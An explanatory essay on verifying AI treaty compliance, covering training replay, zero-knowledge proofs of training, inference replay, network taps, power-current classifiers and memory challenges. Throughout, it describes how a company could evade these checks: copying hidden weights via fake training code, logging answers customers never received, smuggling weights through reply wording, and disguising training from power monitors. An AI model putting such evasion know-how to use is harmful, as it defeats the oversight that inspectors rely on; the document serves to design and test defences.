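An inspector who reruns a stretch of training will usually get slightly different weights, even if the logs are accurate. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

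A graphics chip splits each calculation among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of chip split it differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same model on three types of Nvidia chip and found that the weights diverged even with the same software, seed and settings meant to make results repeatable.

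An inspector therefore has to accept any result that is close enough. Choi and colleagues divide the gap between the rerun weights and the recorded weights by roughly how far the weights moved during the stretch, and require the result to be less than a tolerance ε. Honest companies fail if ε is too small, but a larger ε gives a cheating company room to, for example, edit the weights slightly at each checkpoint. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the successful forgeries of proof-of-learning to this room for error.

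One remedy is to calculate at higher precision than the model needs and round the results regularly to remove small differences between chips. Rounding alone isn't enough, because if one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to a whole number gives 2 and 3, and the difference grows from there. When a result is near the halfway point, the company therefore records which way it rounded, and the inspector copies that choice. The company doesn't record its choice for other results, because copying it could create an error. For example, if the company gets 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, an inspector who gets 1.9999 and also rounds down would get 1.

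With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got exactly the same weights on all three types of chip. They tested it on ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million weights, and a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the higher precision makes training more expensive.

When honest reruns match the original exactly, an inspector can compare hashes instead of distances. The two sides hash their checkpoints, then hash the hashes in pairs until each side has a single hash for the whole run, forming a Merkle tree. If the final hashes differ, they work back down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge then has to rerun only the stretch of training leading to that checkpoint to find out who is wrong. This would help a treaty body decide between a state that alleges cheating and one that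 denies it, although in this scheme the accuser must first repeat the whole run.

If both sides use the same type of chip, they can instead make the chips do every operation in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this made training a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s take 1.6% longer with text sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% longer with sequences of 8,192. Large runs often also split each layer of the model across several chips. Existing ways of fixing the order of operations reduced the speed of communication between those chips by 64 to 89%, and the faster method the team proposes is still only a design.

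Hardware faults would cause occasional mismatches even then. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of about 10 million chip-hours would have 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting a problem. Nobody yet has a reliable test to tell such errors from cheating.

### Training code that doesn't really train

Baker and colleagues point out that exact replay would not catch training code that does not really train. The treaty company could hide the weights of its forbidden model inside a file labelled as training data. Its code would appear to train on the file over thousands of steps, but would actually copy the hidden weights into place a few at a time. An inspector who reran any part of this code would get exactly the recorded checkpoints, because the code did produce them.

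Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this, since the code can ignore the random start and undo the shuffling. Jia and colleagues require training algorithms to come from an approved list, which would exclude crude versions of such code. But frontier developers constantly change their training code, and a list flexible enough to allow those changes might also let through a disguised copying routine.

Replay establishes that the code produces the weights, and a capable AI verifier could read the code to judge whether it learns from the data. It could also run experiments, such as replacing the dataset with another of the same type and checking whether the loss still falls. Real training code should still train a model, while the copying code would produce nonsense. A more careful forger could mix real training with a small amount of copying, and the verifier might miss the copying in a large codebase.

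### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle let the company show that it followed its declared procedure without revealing the data or the weights to anyone. Until recently, this took too much computation to be practical. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. In later work, proving a single fine-tuning step took about 250 seconds for models with up to 13 billion weights. Baker and colleagues estimate that the overhead for proving a full training run is about 500,000 times the computation used in the training itself.

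Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this figure reflects the usual method, not a fundamental limit. Most earlier systems used whole-number arithmetic that suits the proofs, so they proved a slightly different computation from the one on the chip. The new design checks the chip's own arithmetic, including its rounding. It also avoids repeating the training inside the proof, because the company's chips run the training as usual and the proof covers a random sample of the results.

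Before training, the company commits to a description of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The inspecting party then picks random items from the dataset, and the company proves that it ran one full training step on them as described. During the run, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. The inspecting party can later choose a step and some random entries from these results, and the company must prove that the declared calculation gives those entries. Each proof can also enforce a limit that the company accepted in advance, such as a maximum number of operations.

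The company could still write a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never happened, so the design also needs an independent device to record the traffic between the servers.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from forcing a fixed order of operations. They measured that part on the much smaller 7-billion-weight model and estimated the rest. Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000, whereas the step itself takes roughly a second. They therefore suggest proving only ten complete steps in a run of 100,000, along with about 10,600 smaller proofs, for about $326,000 in total.

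The protocol needs little computation because it checks only a sample of steps, but sampling is no better at finding a single false step than a single false log record. If the company falsified one step out of 100,000, checking 1,000 at random would have only a 1% chance of including it. The paper accepts this limitation and calls the protocol "detection-grade".

It lists thirteen open problems:

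| Area | What researchers still have to do |
|---|---|
| Proofs | Find a shortcut for checking large multiplications; make each arithmetic check cheaper; prove a full training step, including the gradients, for a language model with at least a million weights |
| Repeatable computation | Fix the order of operations in the slowest part of training for under 5% extra time; describe the arithmetic of each type of chip precisely |
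| Independent evidence | Build an open device that can hash network traffic at full speed; match that traffic to the model's calculations; observe traffic inside a server; tell hardware faults from cheating |
| Wider use | Cover models that use only some of their weights for each token; cover reinforcement learning; cover runs across several data centres; convert ordinary training code into the required description |

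The proof of a full training step is the riskiest part. Nobody has demonstrated one for a complete language model in the arithmetic that the chips use, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. Their paper is a detailed plan with some supporting measurements, although its title says that verification "is possible". They think a working prototype could be ready in about three years, compared with six to ten for special verification chips. Three years seems optimistic for a plan with so many unsolved parts.

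The plan also covers only the first and simplest stage of training, and only for models that use all their weights for every token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the excluded methods, especially reinforcement learning, are increasingly important to the most capable models. A company could therefore prove every step of the first stage and then teach the model something forbidden in the next.

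The basic protocol also doesn't prove where the starting weights came from, even though the company commits to them. The company could therefore start from a model that it trained on the forbidden dataset before the treaty. Choi and colleagues' seed would address this, because the company would have to generate the starting weights from a public formula. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues discuss a similar addition, but it isn't ready for use.

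## Whether the weights shown are the weights in use

Even an accurate training record accounts for only one set of weights, and the company may be running another. Three sets can go by the same model name:

- the audited weights, which the company hands to the AI verifier;
- the trained weights, which the declared training run produced;
- the weights in use, which answer customers or do work inside the company.

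If a company under the treaty submits the weights of a substitute model, along with the real code and logs from that model's training, the audited weights will match the weights that the training produced. But the company's customers will be using a different model, which nobody has audited.

A company could also submit the model its customers use but invent a harmless training record for it. The audited weights would then match the weights in use, so comparing the two would not reveal the false record. The inspecting party therefore has to link the audited weights to both their training and their use.

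If the inspecting party trusts the chips, attestation can link the weights shown to the weights in use, because a server can sign the hash of the weights it loads. It also slows the server only slightly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model in a chip's protected mode, and a busy server lost less than 3% of its speed. An inspecting party that doesn't trust the chips has to judge from the model's answers which weights are in use.

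### Replaying answers

The company commits to records of prompts and answers from real use so that they can be replayed, and the inspecting party later picks a random sample to check. A program in the sealed environment runs the sampled prompts through the submitted weights and compares the results with the recorded answers.

The results often differ slightly even if the company is honest. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the serving software usually adds random noise to the scores so that answers vary. The inspector can recreate the noise from the random seed, but the scores themselves depend on how each machine rounds. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sent the same prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times without noise and got 80 different answers.

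Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how large a rounding error it would take to explain each mismatch. For every possible token, the inspector's program calculates

total = model's score + temperature × noise

The temperature is a setting that controls how much the answers vary. The token with the highest total is chosen. If "blue" gets 4.50 and "grey" gets 4.45, but the record contains "grey", the gap is only 0.05, which rounding could explain. If the record instead contains "seven", with a total of 1.20, the gap is 3.30, and a different model or setting is more likely. The program averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from machines known to use the declared model and settings.

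Karvonen and colleagues tested this on two models with 8 billion weights and one with 30 billion, Qwen3-30B-A3B. With the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They then deliberately changed the models, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The table shows how well these changes were detected in the 30-billion-weight model, which was the hardest to check. With false alarms kept below 1%, a value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect detection.

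| Change | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model's working memory compressed to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These figures allow for honest operators using different types of chip. When the inspector used the same chips and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change.

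The method requires no extra computation from the operator. The inspector can feed in a whole answer at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it token by token. At typical prices of a few dollars per million tokens, checking 10,000 tokens would cost a few cents. The check requires the weights, so outsiders can't use it on a secret model, but an AI verifier that holds the submitted weights could.

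Averaging over many answers can hide occasional cheating, such as sending one request in 100 to the forbidden model. A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs far less text, and two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression. The operator saves a short summary of the model's internal calculations as it answers, and the inspector recalculates it.

But the company could write an answer with the forbidden model, run the finished text through the submitted model, and save the summary from that second run, which would match. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call this kind of evidence "a proof of reconstructability rather than generation authenticity". An operator trying to save money would gain nothing from running both models, but a state hiding a forbidden model would probably accept the extra computation. Token-DiFR should detect this trick, because the submitted weights would not have chosen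 the same tokens with the recorded seed.

### Records of answers that nobody received

A company can defeat both methods by answering customers with the forbidden model, running the same prompts through the submitted model, and recording only the second set of answers. Every replay then matches, because the submitted weights produced the recorded answers. According to its 2026 conference abstract, *DiFR* offers "retroactive verification of any logged inference request", but a logged answer may not be the one the customer received.

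If the service is public, the inspecting party can test whether the weights shown are the ones in use by becoming a customer. It sends requests from accounts that the company can't recognise, so the company has to choose which model will answer before it knows which requests are tests. The inspecting party keeps the answers and later checks that the company's committed records contain the same answers. The sealed environment then replays those records.

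The seed must also be fixed in advance. If the company could choose each token's seed afterwards, it could search for seeds that make a false answer appear genuine. Karvonen and colleagues recommend letting customers choose the seed for each request, which would prevent this. They also warn against testing only with the noise switched off, because a dishonest operator could use the genuine model only for those requests.

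### Matching every bit

As with replays of training, a tolerance for rounding errors gives a cheating company some freedom. In this case, the company could use modified software or process secret requests alongside the declared ones. Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that inspectors usually don't need this tolerance.

Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. In tests with ordinary software on Nvidia chips, Cankaya got bit-for-bit identical results after fixing the chip type, the software versions, the number format, the way the model was split across chips, and the batch size. The contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference. Most of these conditions stay the same while a server is running, so the batch size is the only extra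 number the operator has to record for each pass through the model.

The exception was some software for compressed models, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Switching routines fixed this for one of the affected models.

Cankaya also built a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. An inspector could use it to check a company's results on hardware the inspector trusts. Most tests covered single blocks of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, but one covered a full pass through the model. The program is presumably slow, so it would suit spot checks better than routine replay.

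Recording one extra number may not be enough for exact replay in a large commercial service. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a much longer list of what to record, including the order of requests and the state and history of the cache, where servers keep earlier calculations for reuse. It warns that results may differ even with all of this recorded. The company would also have to preserve old software, because Cankaya found that major updates to the mathematical libraries changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5%.

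Operators could instead use software that gives the same result at any batch size, but this slows the service. Cankaya cites a loss of about 20%, while *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports about 61% for an early version and 34% for a later one.

Even approximate replay limits what someone can hide in a model's answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who controls a server and smuggles out the weights by encoding them in the wording of ordinary replies. Their scheme estimates how much variation honest machines produce, which limits the information an attacker can hide in the replies. They tested it on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights and report that strong protection adds minimal cost for the operator.

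Suppose rounding leaves 2% of tokens open to choice, with three acceptable options for each. An attacker could then hide about 0.02 × log₂ 3, or 0.03 bits, per token. Sending out 800 gigabytes of weights at that rate would take about 200 trillion tokens. A forbidden model would have just as little freedom to depart from the submitted model's answers. Cankaya notes that statistical checks can reduce this freedom but not remove it.

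Replay requires the company to put its weights in the sealed environment. A cryptographic proof could avoid that, but it is slow to produce. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), an ordinary processor checked a run of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 in 46 seconds without having the weights. Producing the run and its proof took 13.9 hours, after 5.4 hours of preparation. The proof covered only 5 of the calculation's 163 pieces, so if the sample is random, any particular piece has about a 3% chance of being checked.

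### Testing a service with ordinary questions

An inspector without access to the company's records can still send prompts to the public service and compare its answers with those of a trusted copy of the declared model. If the model is secret, the comparison answers have to come from running the submitted weights in the sealed environment.

Cai and colleagues tested several ways to detect an operator that swaps models to save money. Asking a model what it was revealed its family but not its size or whether it was compressed, and a hidden instruction could make it claim to be a different model. In earlier work, text classifiers had identified different models about 98% of the time, and larger and smaller versions of the same model about 80% of the time, but on compressed copies they were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Test scores also helped little, since compressing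 the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 lowered its score on a general-knowledge test only from 78.2% to 77.8%.

A statistical comparison of many answers could detect some compressed models if the operator used them for every request. When only 20% of the answers came from the compressed copy, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. Comparing the probabilities the model gave each token was more sensitive, but many services don't disclose them.

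A more recent test, in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), flagged a different underlying model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature only 8% of the time. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the operator kept the same model and changed how much it reasoned before answering, so a flag may mean only that an honest company changed a setting.

Coding agents give an inspector more behaviour to compare. They are models that read, edit and test software through a controlling program called a harness. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents three small programming tasks, each in two versions. In one task, the first test run sometimes failed with a temporary error. In another, a supplied test sometimes contradicted the instructions. The researchers turned each agent's actions into 272 measurements, such as whether it checked its work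 after the last edit, and compared these with earlier measurements from known models.

The experiments covered 24 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, with three harnesses. The method picked the right model 91 to 99% of the time when every candidate was already in its library. A second experiment, which included unfamiliar models, is more relevant because a secret model trained in breach of a treaty wouldn't be in the library. In that experiment, the method correctly identified 71 to 76% of samples from known models and wrongly accepted 12 to 15% of samples from unfamiliar models as known.

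Even a much better score would not prove that a service uses particular weights. Two different models can give similar answers to every question an inspector asks, and an operator that recognises the questions can send them to the genuine model while using another for everyone else. Wang and colleagues cite work in which an operator trained a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. They didn't test their own method against such imitation or against agents that switch between models, and they describe their results as behavioural evidence, not attestation. An inspector could reasonably demand a replay after a suspicious result, but shouldn't treat a good result as clearance.

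### Small changes to the model and its surroundings

A company might run a slightly altered version of the weights it submitted. It could fine-tune the submitted model on a small forbidden dataset or attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software can load and unload. If the adapter adds a narrow skill, such as a laboratory technique, most everyday answers will hardly change. Karvonen and colleagues tested compression, wrong settings and software bugs, so their detection rates don't apply to this case.

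Exact replay should be better at detecting an adapter, because an active adapter changes the model's internal numbers even when the output text stays the same. The operator has to record some of those numbers, since comparing only the text could miss the change. If the operator loads the adapter only for selected requests, the verifier has to replay at least one of those requests to detect it.

A compressed copy is easier to detect by replay but harder to detect by outside questioning. Using one probably doesn't break a rule about training data, but the copy isn't the model the AI verifier tested, and Cai and colleagues warn that compression may affect safety. The company should therefore submit every compressed version it uses. Otherwise, it could blame compression for a mismatch that a forbidden model caused.

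The same weights can also behave very differently with a new system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation. Replay uses the whole recorded input, including the system prompt, so the weights will match even if the prompt contains instructions to ignore the model's safeguards. The AI verifier has to read and judge those instructions separately.

If the company leaves the instructions out of the record, the replay will probably diverge. Karvonen and colleagues saw something similar when they tested five public services offering the same Llama model. Two of the three services that differed most from the reference used an older conversation format and system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference.

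Tools are harder to check, because a replay can confirm that the model called a program but not what the program did. In Jin and colleagues' experiment with attested safety filters, the unchecked part was instead the chatbot's underlying model, GPT-5.1. It ran on another company's servers, and users had to trust that it was the right one.

The methods link different sets of weights and depend on different records:

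| Method | Link it tests | Record of real use it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of training | Audited weights to trained weights | None |
| Attestation | Audited weights to weights in use | Signed hashes from the machines in use |
| Replay of answers | Audited weights to weights in use | Full prompts, answers, seeds and settings |
| Exact replay | Audited weights to weights in use | The same, plus batch sizes, software versions and some internal numbers |
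| Outside questioning | Audited weights to the public service, as evidence only | Answers that the inspecting party collects itself |

### Models used only inside the company

Outsiders cannot query a model that runs only inside the treaty company. The company could serve its customers the submitted model, keep honest records of that service, and let only its own researchers use the forbidden one. Every replay of those records would match, and every outside test would pass.

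An inspector could ask for an account on the internal system, but the company would know which requests were the inspector's and could send them to the submitted model. The forbidden model's answers may not go to a person at all. If it writes code for other programs or generates training data, nobody outside the company has a copy of its output to compare with the records.

The example rules in the working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* would require approval for a model before any use, including purely internal use. The draft proposes capturing evidence of every pass through every model on the monitored machines. The inspecting party would receive only commitments to this evidence and could challenge them at random. The company would also label the data, for example by stating which stretch contains the answer to a particular request. The inspecting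 party would treat these labels as claims to check, and replay could test whether an approved model produced the answer.

According to the draft, an approved model doing forbidden work is harder to detect than an unapproved model. All the weights would match, so the AI verifier would have to find the violation by reading the prompts and answers.

Both checks require the capture to cover internal work as well as the public service. If the company chooses which requests to record, it can leave out everything its researchers ask the forbidden model. The inspecting party therefore needs a record from equipment that copies the traffic whether or not the company wants it recorded.

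## Cross-checks against network traffic, power and memory

An electricity meter that the inspecting party controls limits what the company can claim in its own records. But the company could still explain a high reading in several ways, such as a hardware test or customer work that nobody logged. Measuring the data that left the building that day would rule out some of these explanations.

### A tap on every cable

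Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose installing a network tap on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The tap hashes the traffic and sends the inspecting party only the hashes, while the company keeps the data. When the inspecting party challenges some of the hashes, the company must reveal the data behind them inside the sealed environment and say which declared work produced it. A program there repeats the work and checks that it produces the same data.

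This would catch a company that answers customers with the forbidden model but records answers from the submitted one, because the tap hashes the answer that left the data centre, and the submitted model wouldn't reproduce it. The tap would also cover answers to the company's own researchers, as long as they work outside the data centre.

The tap can't detect where one answer ends and the next begins. It hashes a fixed number of packets at a time, whatever they contain. Suppose it hashes 150 packets together, each packet carries one token, and two customers receive answers of 120 and 70 tokens, one after the other. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the company has to supply both prompts and both answers before the hash can be checked.

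Hashing packets in groups also makes the answers harder to guess from their hashes. If each hash covered a single token, the inspecting party would need to try only about 200,000 possibilities. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess almost any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in a packet or hashing about 100 packets together.

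Storing a year of traffic would be affordable. For 100,000 chips, the number the treaty company has, the traffic would take up an estimated 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) at most. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

### How each side checks the other's device

A tap that reads all the company's traffic and is connected to a rival state is a security risk, and neither side can trust a device that only the other controls. The design therefore uses optical splitters. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that light entering one leaves through both. A splitter has no electronics that could run a hidden program, and either side can examine it under a microscope.

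A hash leaves the building in four steps:

1. A device that the inspecting party relies on computes the hash and sends it out as light.
2. A splitter gives the company a copy. The company computes the same hash from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the device sent anything else.
3. The light could still carry a hidden message in its timing or wavelength. The company's device therefore receives the hash and sends it again as new light, on its own schedule.
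4. The company could alter the hash at this point, so a second splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the inspecting party's device, which compares it with the original.

Neither side needs to trust the other's chips, so the two states don't have to settle whether rivals could ever share one.

The company might also hide messages in parts of the outgoing traffic that a replay can't check. For example, a computer opening a connection usually picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, and that choice could carry nearly 15 bits. The gateway therefore contains an active warden, a device that overwrites such fields with numbers from a joint coin toss. Both sides watch its output through splitters to check that it uses the right numbers. The gaps between packets could also carry a message, so the warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

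### What the gateway doesn't stop

Cankaya and colleagues have designed this gateway but haven't built it. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built wardens that work at that speed, and Cankaya's team expects a few engineers could produce a demonstration device within months.

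The gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the building, but it doesn't directly prevent the work, so the treaty company could still train the forbidden model inside. It would have trouble moving 800 gigabytes of weights out or letting anyone outside use the model, because the traffic would have to match some declared work. But some hidden computations have very short results, such as a password or a yes-or-no answer, and Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every last bit is probably futile.

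The largest leak identified is in the text of the model's answers. Replay that allows for rounding errors leaves room to hide about 0.1 bits per token. If the treaty company's 100,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, that would come to 20 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out 800 gigabytes in under four days. This is a worst case, in which every chip runs at full speed and the company controls every answer. Exact replay could eliminate most of this leak, so the gateway's usefulness depends heavily on whether exact replay works in large commercial services.

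User prompts can contain anything, so the company could also send instructions or data in the other direction, to a hidden program, by disguising them as ordinary requests. The tap would hash these requests too, but an AI verifier that opened them might not recognise a coded message.

The gateway also has to be the only way in or out for data. Someone could carry a drive through the door, or equipment inside could send signals by radio, through the power lines or as heat, so inspectors have to guard the building and check its wiring. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya's wider working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes keeping such signals below kilobits per second as much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, sending 800 gigabytes would take about 200 years.

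### One request, from capture to verdict

The draft shows how the taps would fit into a full inspection. Suppose a customer asks one of the treaty company's models to summarise a contract. The request and the summary both pass through a tap, mixed with file transfers, maintenance work and other customers' traffic. The tap hashes all this traffic in slices and sends out the hashes. Both sides store the hashes and note when they arrived, because a timestamp from the tap could contain a hidden message. The company keeps the data and writes a manifest listing which hashes cover each request.

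Weeks later, the inspecting party picks those hashes at random and sends a challenge into the sealed environment over a one-way link. The company supplies the data, the manifest entries and the settings needed for a replay. The environment contains at least three separate sets of computers: one the company trusts, one the inspecting party trusts and one from a third party. Each set reassembles the request and the summary from the slices and checks them against the hashes and the manifest. It then repeats the calculation to confirm that the declared model wrote the summary.

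An AI verifier, or a simpler program, waits until then to judge whether the model was approved and whether the customer's use of it was allowed. The three sets of computers compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree. If they find no violation, the message to the inspecting party may contain only the hashes they checked.

### Why training is harder to monitor

When a model answers queries, most of the important information enters and leaves as text. A self-contained group of a few hundred chips can do this work, so the parties could tap the traffic entering and leaving each group. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange gradients at every step, so gradients would cross a boundary drawn around a few hundred of them.

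The parties could draw the boundary around the whole cluster instead, but then a tap might capture little traffic between the dataset going in and the finished weights coming out. Or they could tap the cables inside the cluster, which carry far more data than those to the outside. The draft suggests sampling these cables at random, because capturing everything would be too expensive. Engineers still have to find out whether passive splitters work on such fast links under realistic conditions.

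Replay is also harder for training. A program can recompute the answer to one query without rerunning the others, but each training step depends on the weights from the step before. In reply to a reader of the draft, Cankaya suggested starting with queries and relying on audits of finished models until methods for monitoring training are ready.

That would delay the part that matters most for the treaty company, since its treaty is about training. The taps would still limit what the company could do with a forbidden model, because that model's answers would fail a replay.

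The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot with network taps and the DiFR replay method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices and publishes its findings, including failures. Amodo doesn't report results from either project.

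### Power use and chip telemetry

Power measurements can provide evidence of training inside a building even if no results leave it. For the same number of tokens, training takes about three times as much computation as answering queries, because it also requires calculating gradients. A meter for the whole building would show that the chips were busy, but the company could say they were serving customers. Readings from individual chips can give more specific evidence of what the chips were doing.

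Chips already report their power use, temperature and memory use, and these readings are called telemetry. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training.

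They then tried 20 families of disguise. The classifier did worst when the evader knew how it worked and used a disguise missing from its training examples. In that case it detected 43 to 87% of the disguised training. Once the researchers added examples of these disguises, the classifier caught all of it. But the company's software reports the readings, so the company could invent them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that the method needs protected hardware, which has all the weaknesses of attestation.

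An inspecting party can avoid this by bringing its own instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. A classifier using only the current distinguished between training, queries and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training examples.

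They also recorded four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they trained it on three at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% under the hardest, depending on the model. Updating a model's weights causes a brief dip in power, and a rule that checked for this dip raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%.

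Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so training disguised in a new way may evade them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that needs no such examples. The inspecting party records the current while the chip does each kind of declared work, then raises an alarm whenever later readings look different. Kimpson hid bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among a model's ordinary answers on one H200. The monitor detected all 188 bursts counted in the result, with a median delay of three seconds, but an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time.

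The method's weak point is its reference recordings, because the inspecting party has to make them on the company's chips. One set is used to learn what declared work looks like, and another to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training. It still detected undisguised training and raised no alarm during declared work, so nobody would have noticed this failure. Inspectors are more likely to notice if they leave a kind of declared work out of both sets. When Kimpson left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of it.

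Kimpson compares the reference recording to the template in a warhead inspection, which is useful only if it comes from a real warhead. While the reference is being recorded, the inspecting party has to watch closely enough to know that the chip isn't secretly training.

None of the tested disguises adapted to Kimpson's monitor. The test used one chip running a model with only 168 million weights, which is far simpler than a data centre that serves many models. Kimpson cites companion work in which a monitor detected hidden training in simulated readings for a whole data centre, but real readings would be a better test.

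An AI verifier could also interpret such measurements. The draft describes an inspector agent, built by Hausenloy and Li, that uses Claude to read a chip's telemetry and judge whether the chip is training a model or answering queries, and how large the model is. The agent gives a confidence level and identifies the readings behind its verdict. The draft doesn't report the agent's accuracy. A conventional classifier is probably cheaper and easier to test for this narrow job, but an AI verifier could also compare the measurements with the company's code and logs.

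### Timed questions about memory

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of chip use that an inspector can observe without trusting the chip or the computer that controls it. They describe their timing and memory measurements as statistical indicators, which would add to other evidence.

A memory challenge is a more specific test, in which the inspecting party asks a machine for random pieces of data it should be holding, such as parts of the declared weights, and times the answers. The draft estimates that a server can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Fetching the data from another server takes one to two microseconds, and even a very fast solid-state drive takes about three microseconds. A slow answer therefore suggests the data was not in the machine's own memory.

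This is still mostly a proposal. Cankaya doesn't know of any demonstration in which a probe on the network used timing to distinguish one server's memory from another's. Most existing designs put the probe beside the memory, and fitting one to every server would be expensive. Even a successful challenge confirms only that the declared weights are present, and the machine could also hold a forbidden model.

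To rule that out, inspectors can load enough random data onto the machine that it should fill the memory, then ask for the data at randomly chosen positions. Suppose a group of machines has 10,000 gigabytes of memory and the company tries to keep a hidden 800-gigabyte model there. It has to discard 8% of the random data, so 50 requests have about a 98% chance of hitting a missing piece. The test works only if the company can't compress the random data or recalculate it on demand. Inspectors also have to disconnect the machines or time the answers precisely, because the company could otherwise fetch missing pieces from elsewhere.

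Passing this test also proves that the company has wiped the machine, since the random data has replaced its previous contents. Together with the taps, regular wiping would make hidden training less useful, because the company would lose the new weights unless it got them past the taps before the next wipe. The company would also have to save its legitimate work elsewhere before each wipe, but the taps could record that too.

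The draft estimates that filling the working memory of a group of machines would take tens of minutes and that filling solid-state drives would take hours. A half-hour wipe every week would take up about 0.3% of the chips' time. Drives also have spare capacity that is hard to erase, and researchers still have to work out whether a company could hide data there. Amodo has begun experiments with wiping, which the draft describes as early work in progress.

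### What a mismatch proves

With enough checks, even an honest company will eventually fail one. The draft counts a challenge as failed only when the company can't produce the data behind a hash or produces data that doesn't match it. A failed replay or a disagreement between the computers in the sealed environment leads to an investigation instead.

| Mismatch | Possible fault | Possible deception | A reasonable next step |
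|---|---|---|---|
| The data is missing or doesn't match its hash | A disk failed or a stored bit flipped | The company destroyed or altered the data | Look for a backup and open the neighbouring records |
| Replay gives a different answer | The company recorded the wrong software version or batch size | Another model wrote the answer | Repeat the replay on the same type of chip |
| The computers in the sealed environment disagree | One of them is faulty | One side tampered with its own computer | Examine the computer whose result differs from the other two |
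| The power monitor raises an alarm | The chip did harmless work that nobody declared | The chip was training a forbidden model | Open and replay the network records for that hour |

The company could not easily blame a hash mismatch on the tap. The design lets the company recompute every hash when the tap sends it, so the company should have objected then if a hash was wrong.

A power alarm is much weaker evidence. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time that the chip was doing undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also responded to training in which the program discarded every update and the model never changed. Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but doesn't by itself mean a state has broken the rules.

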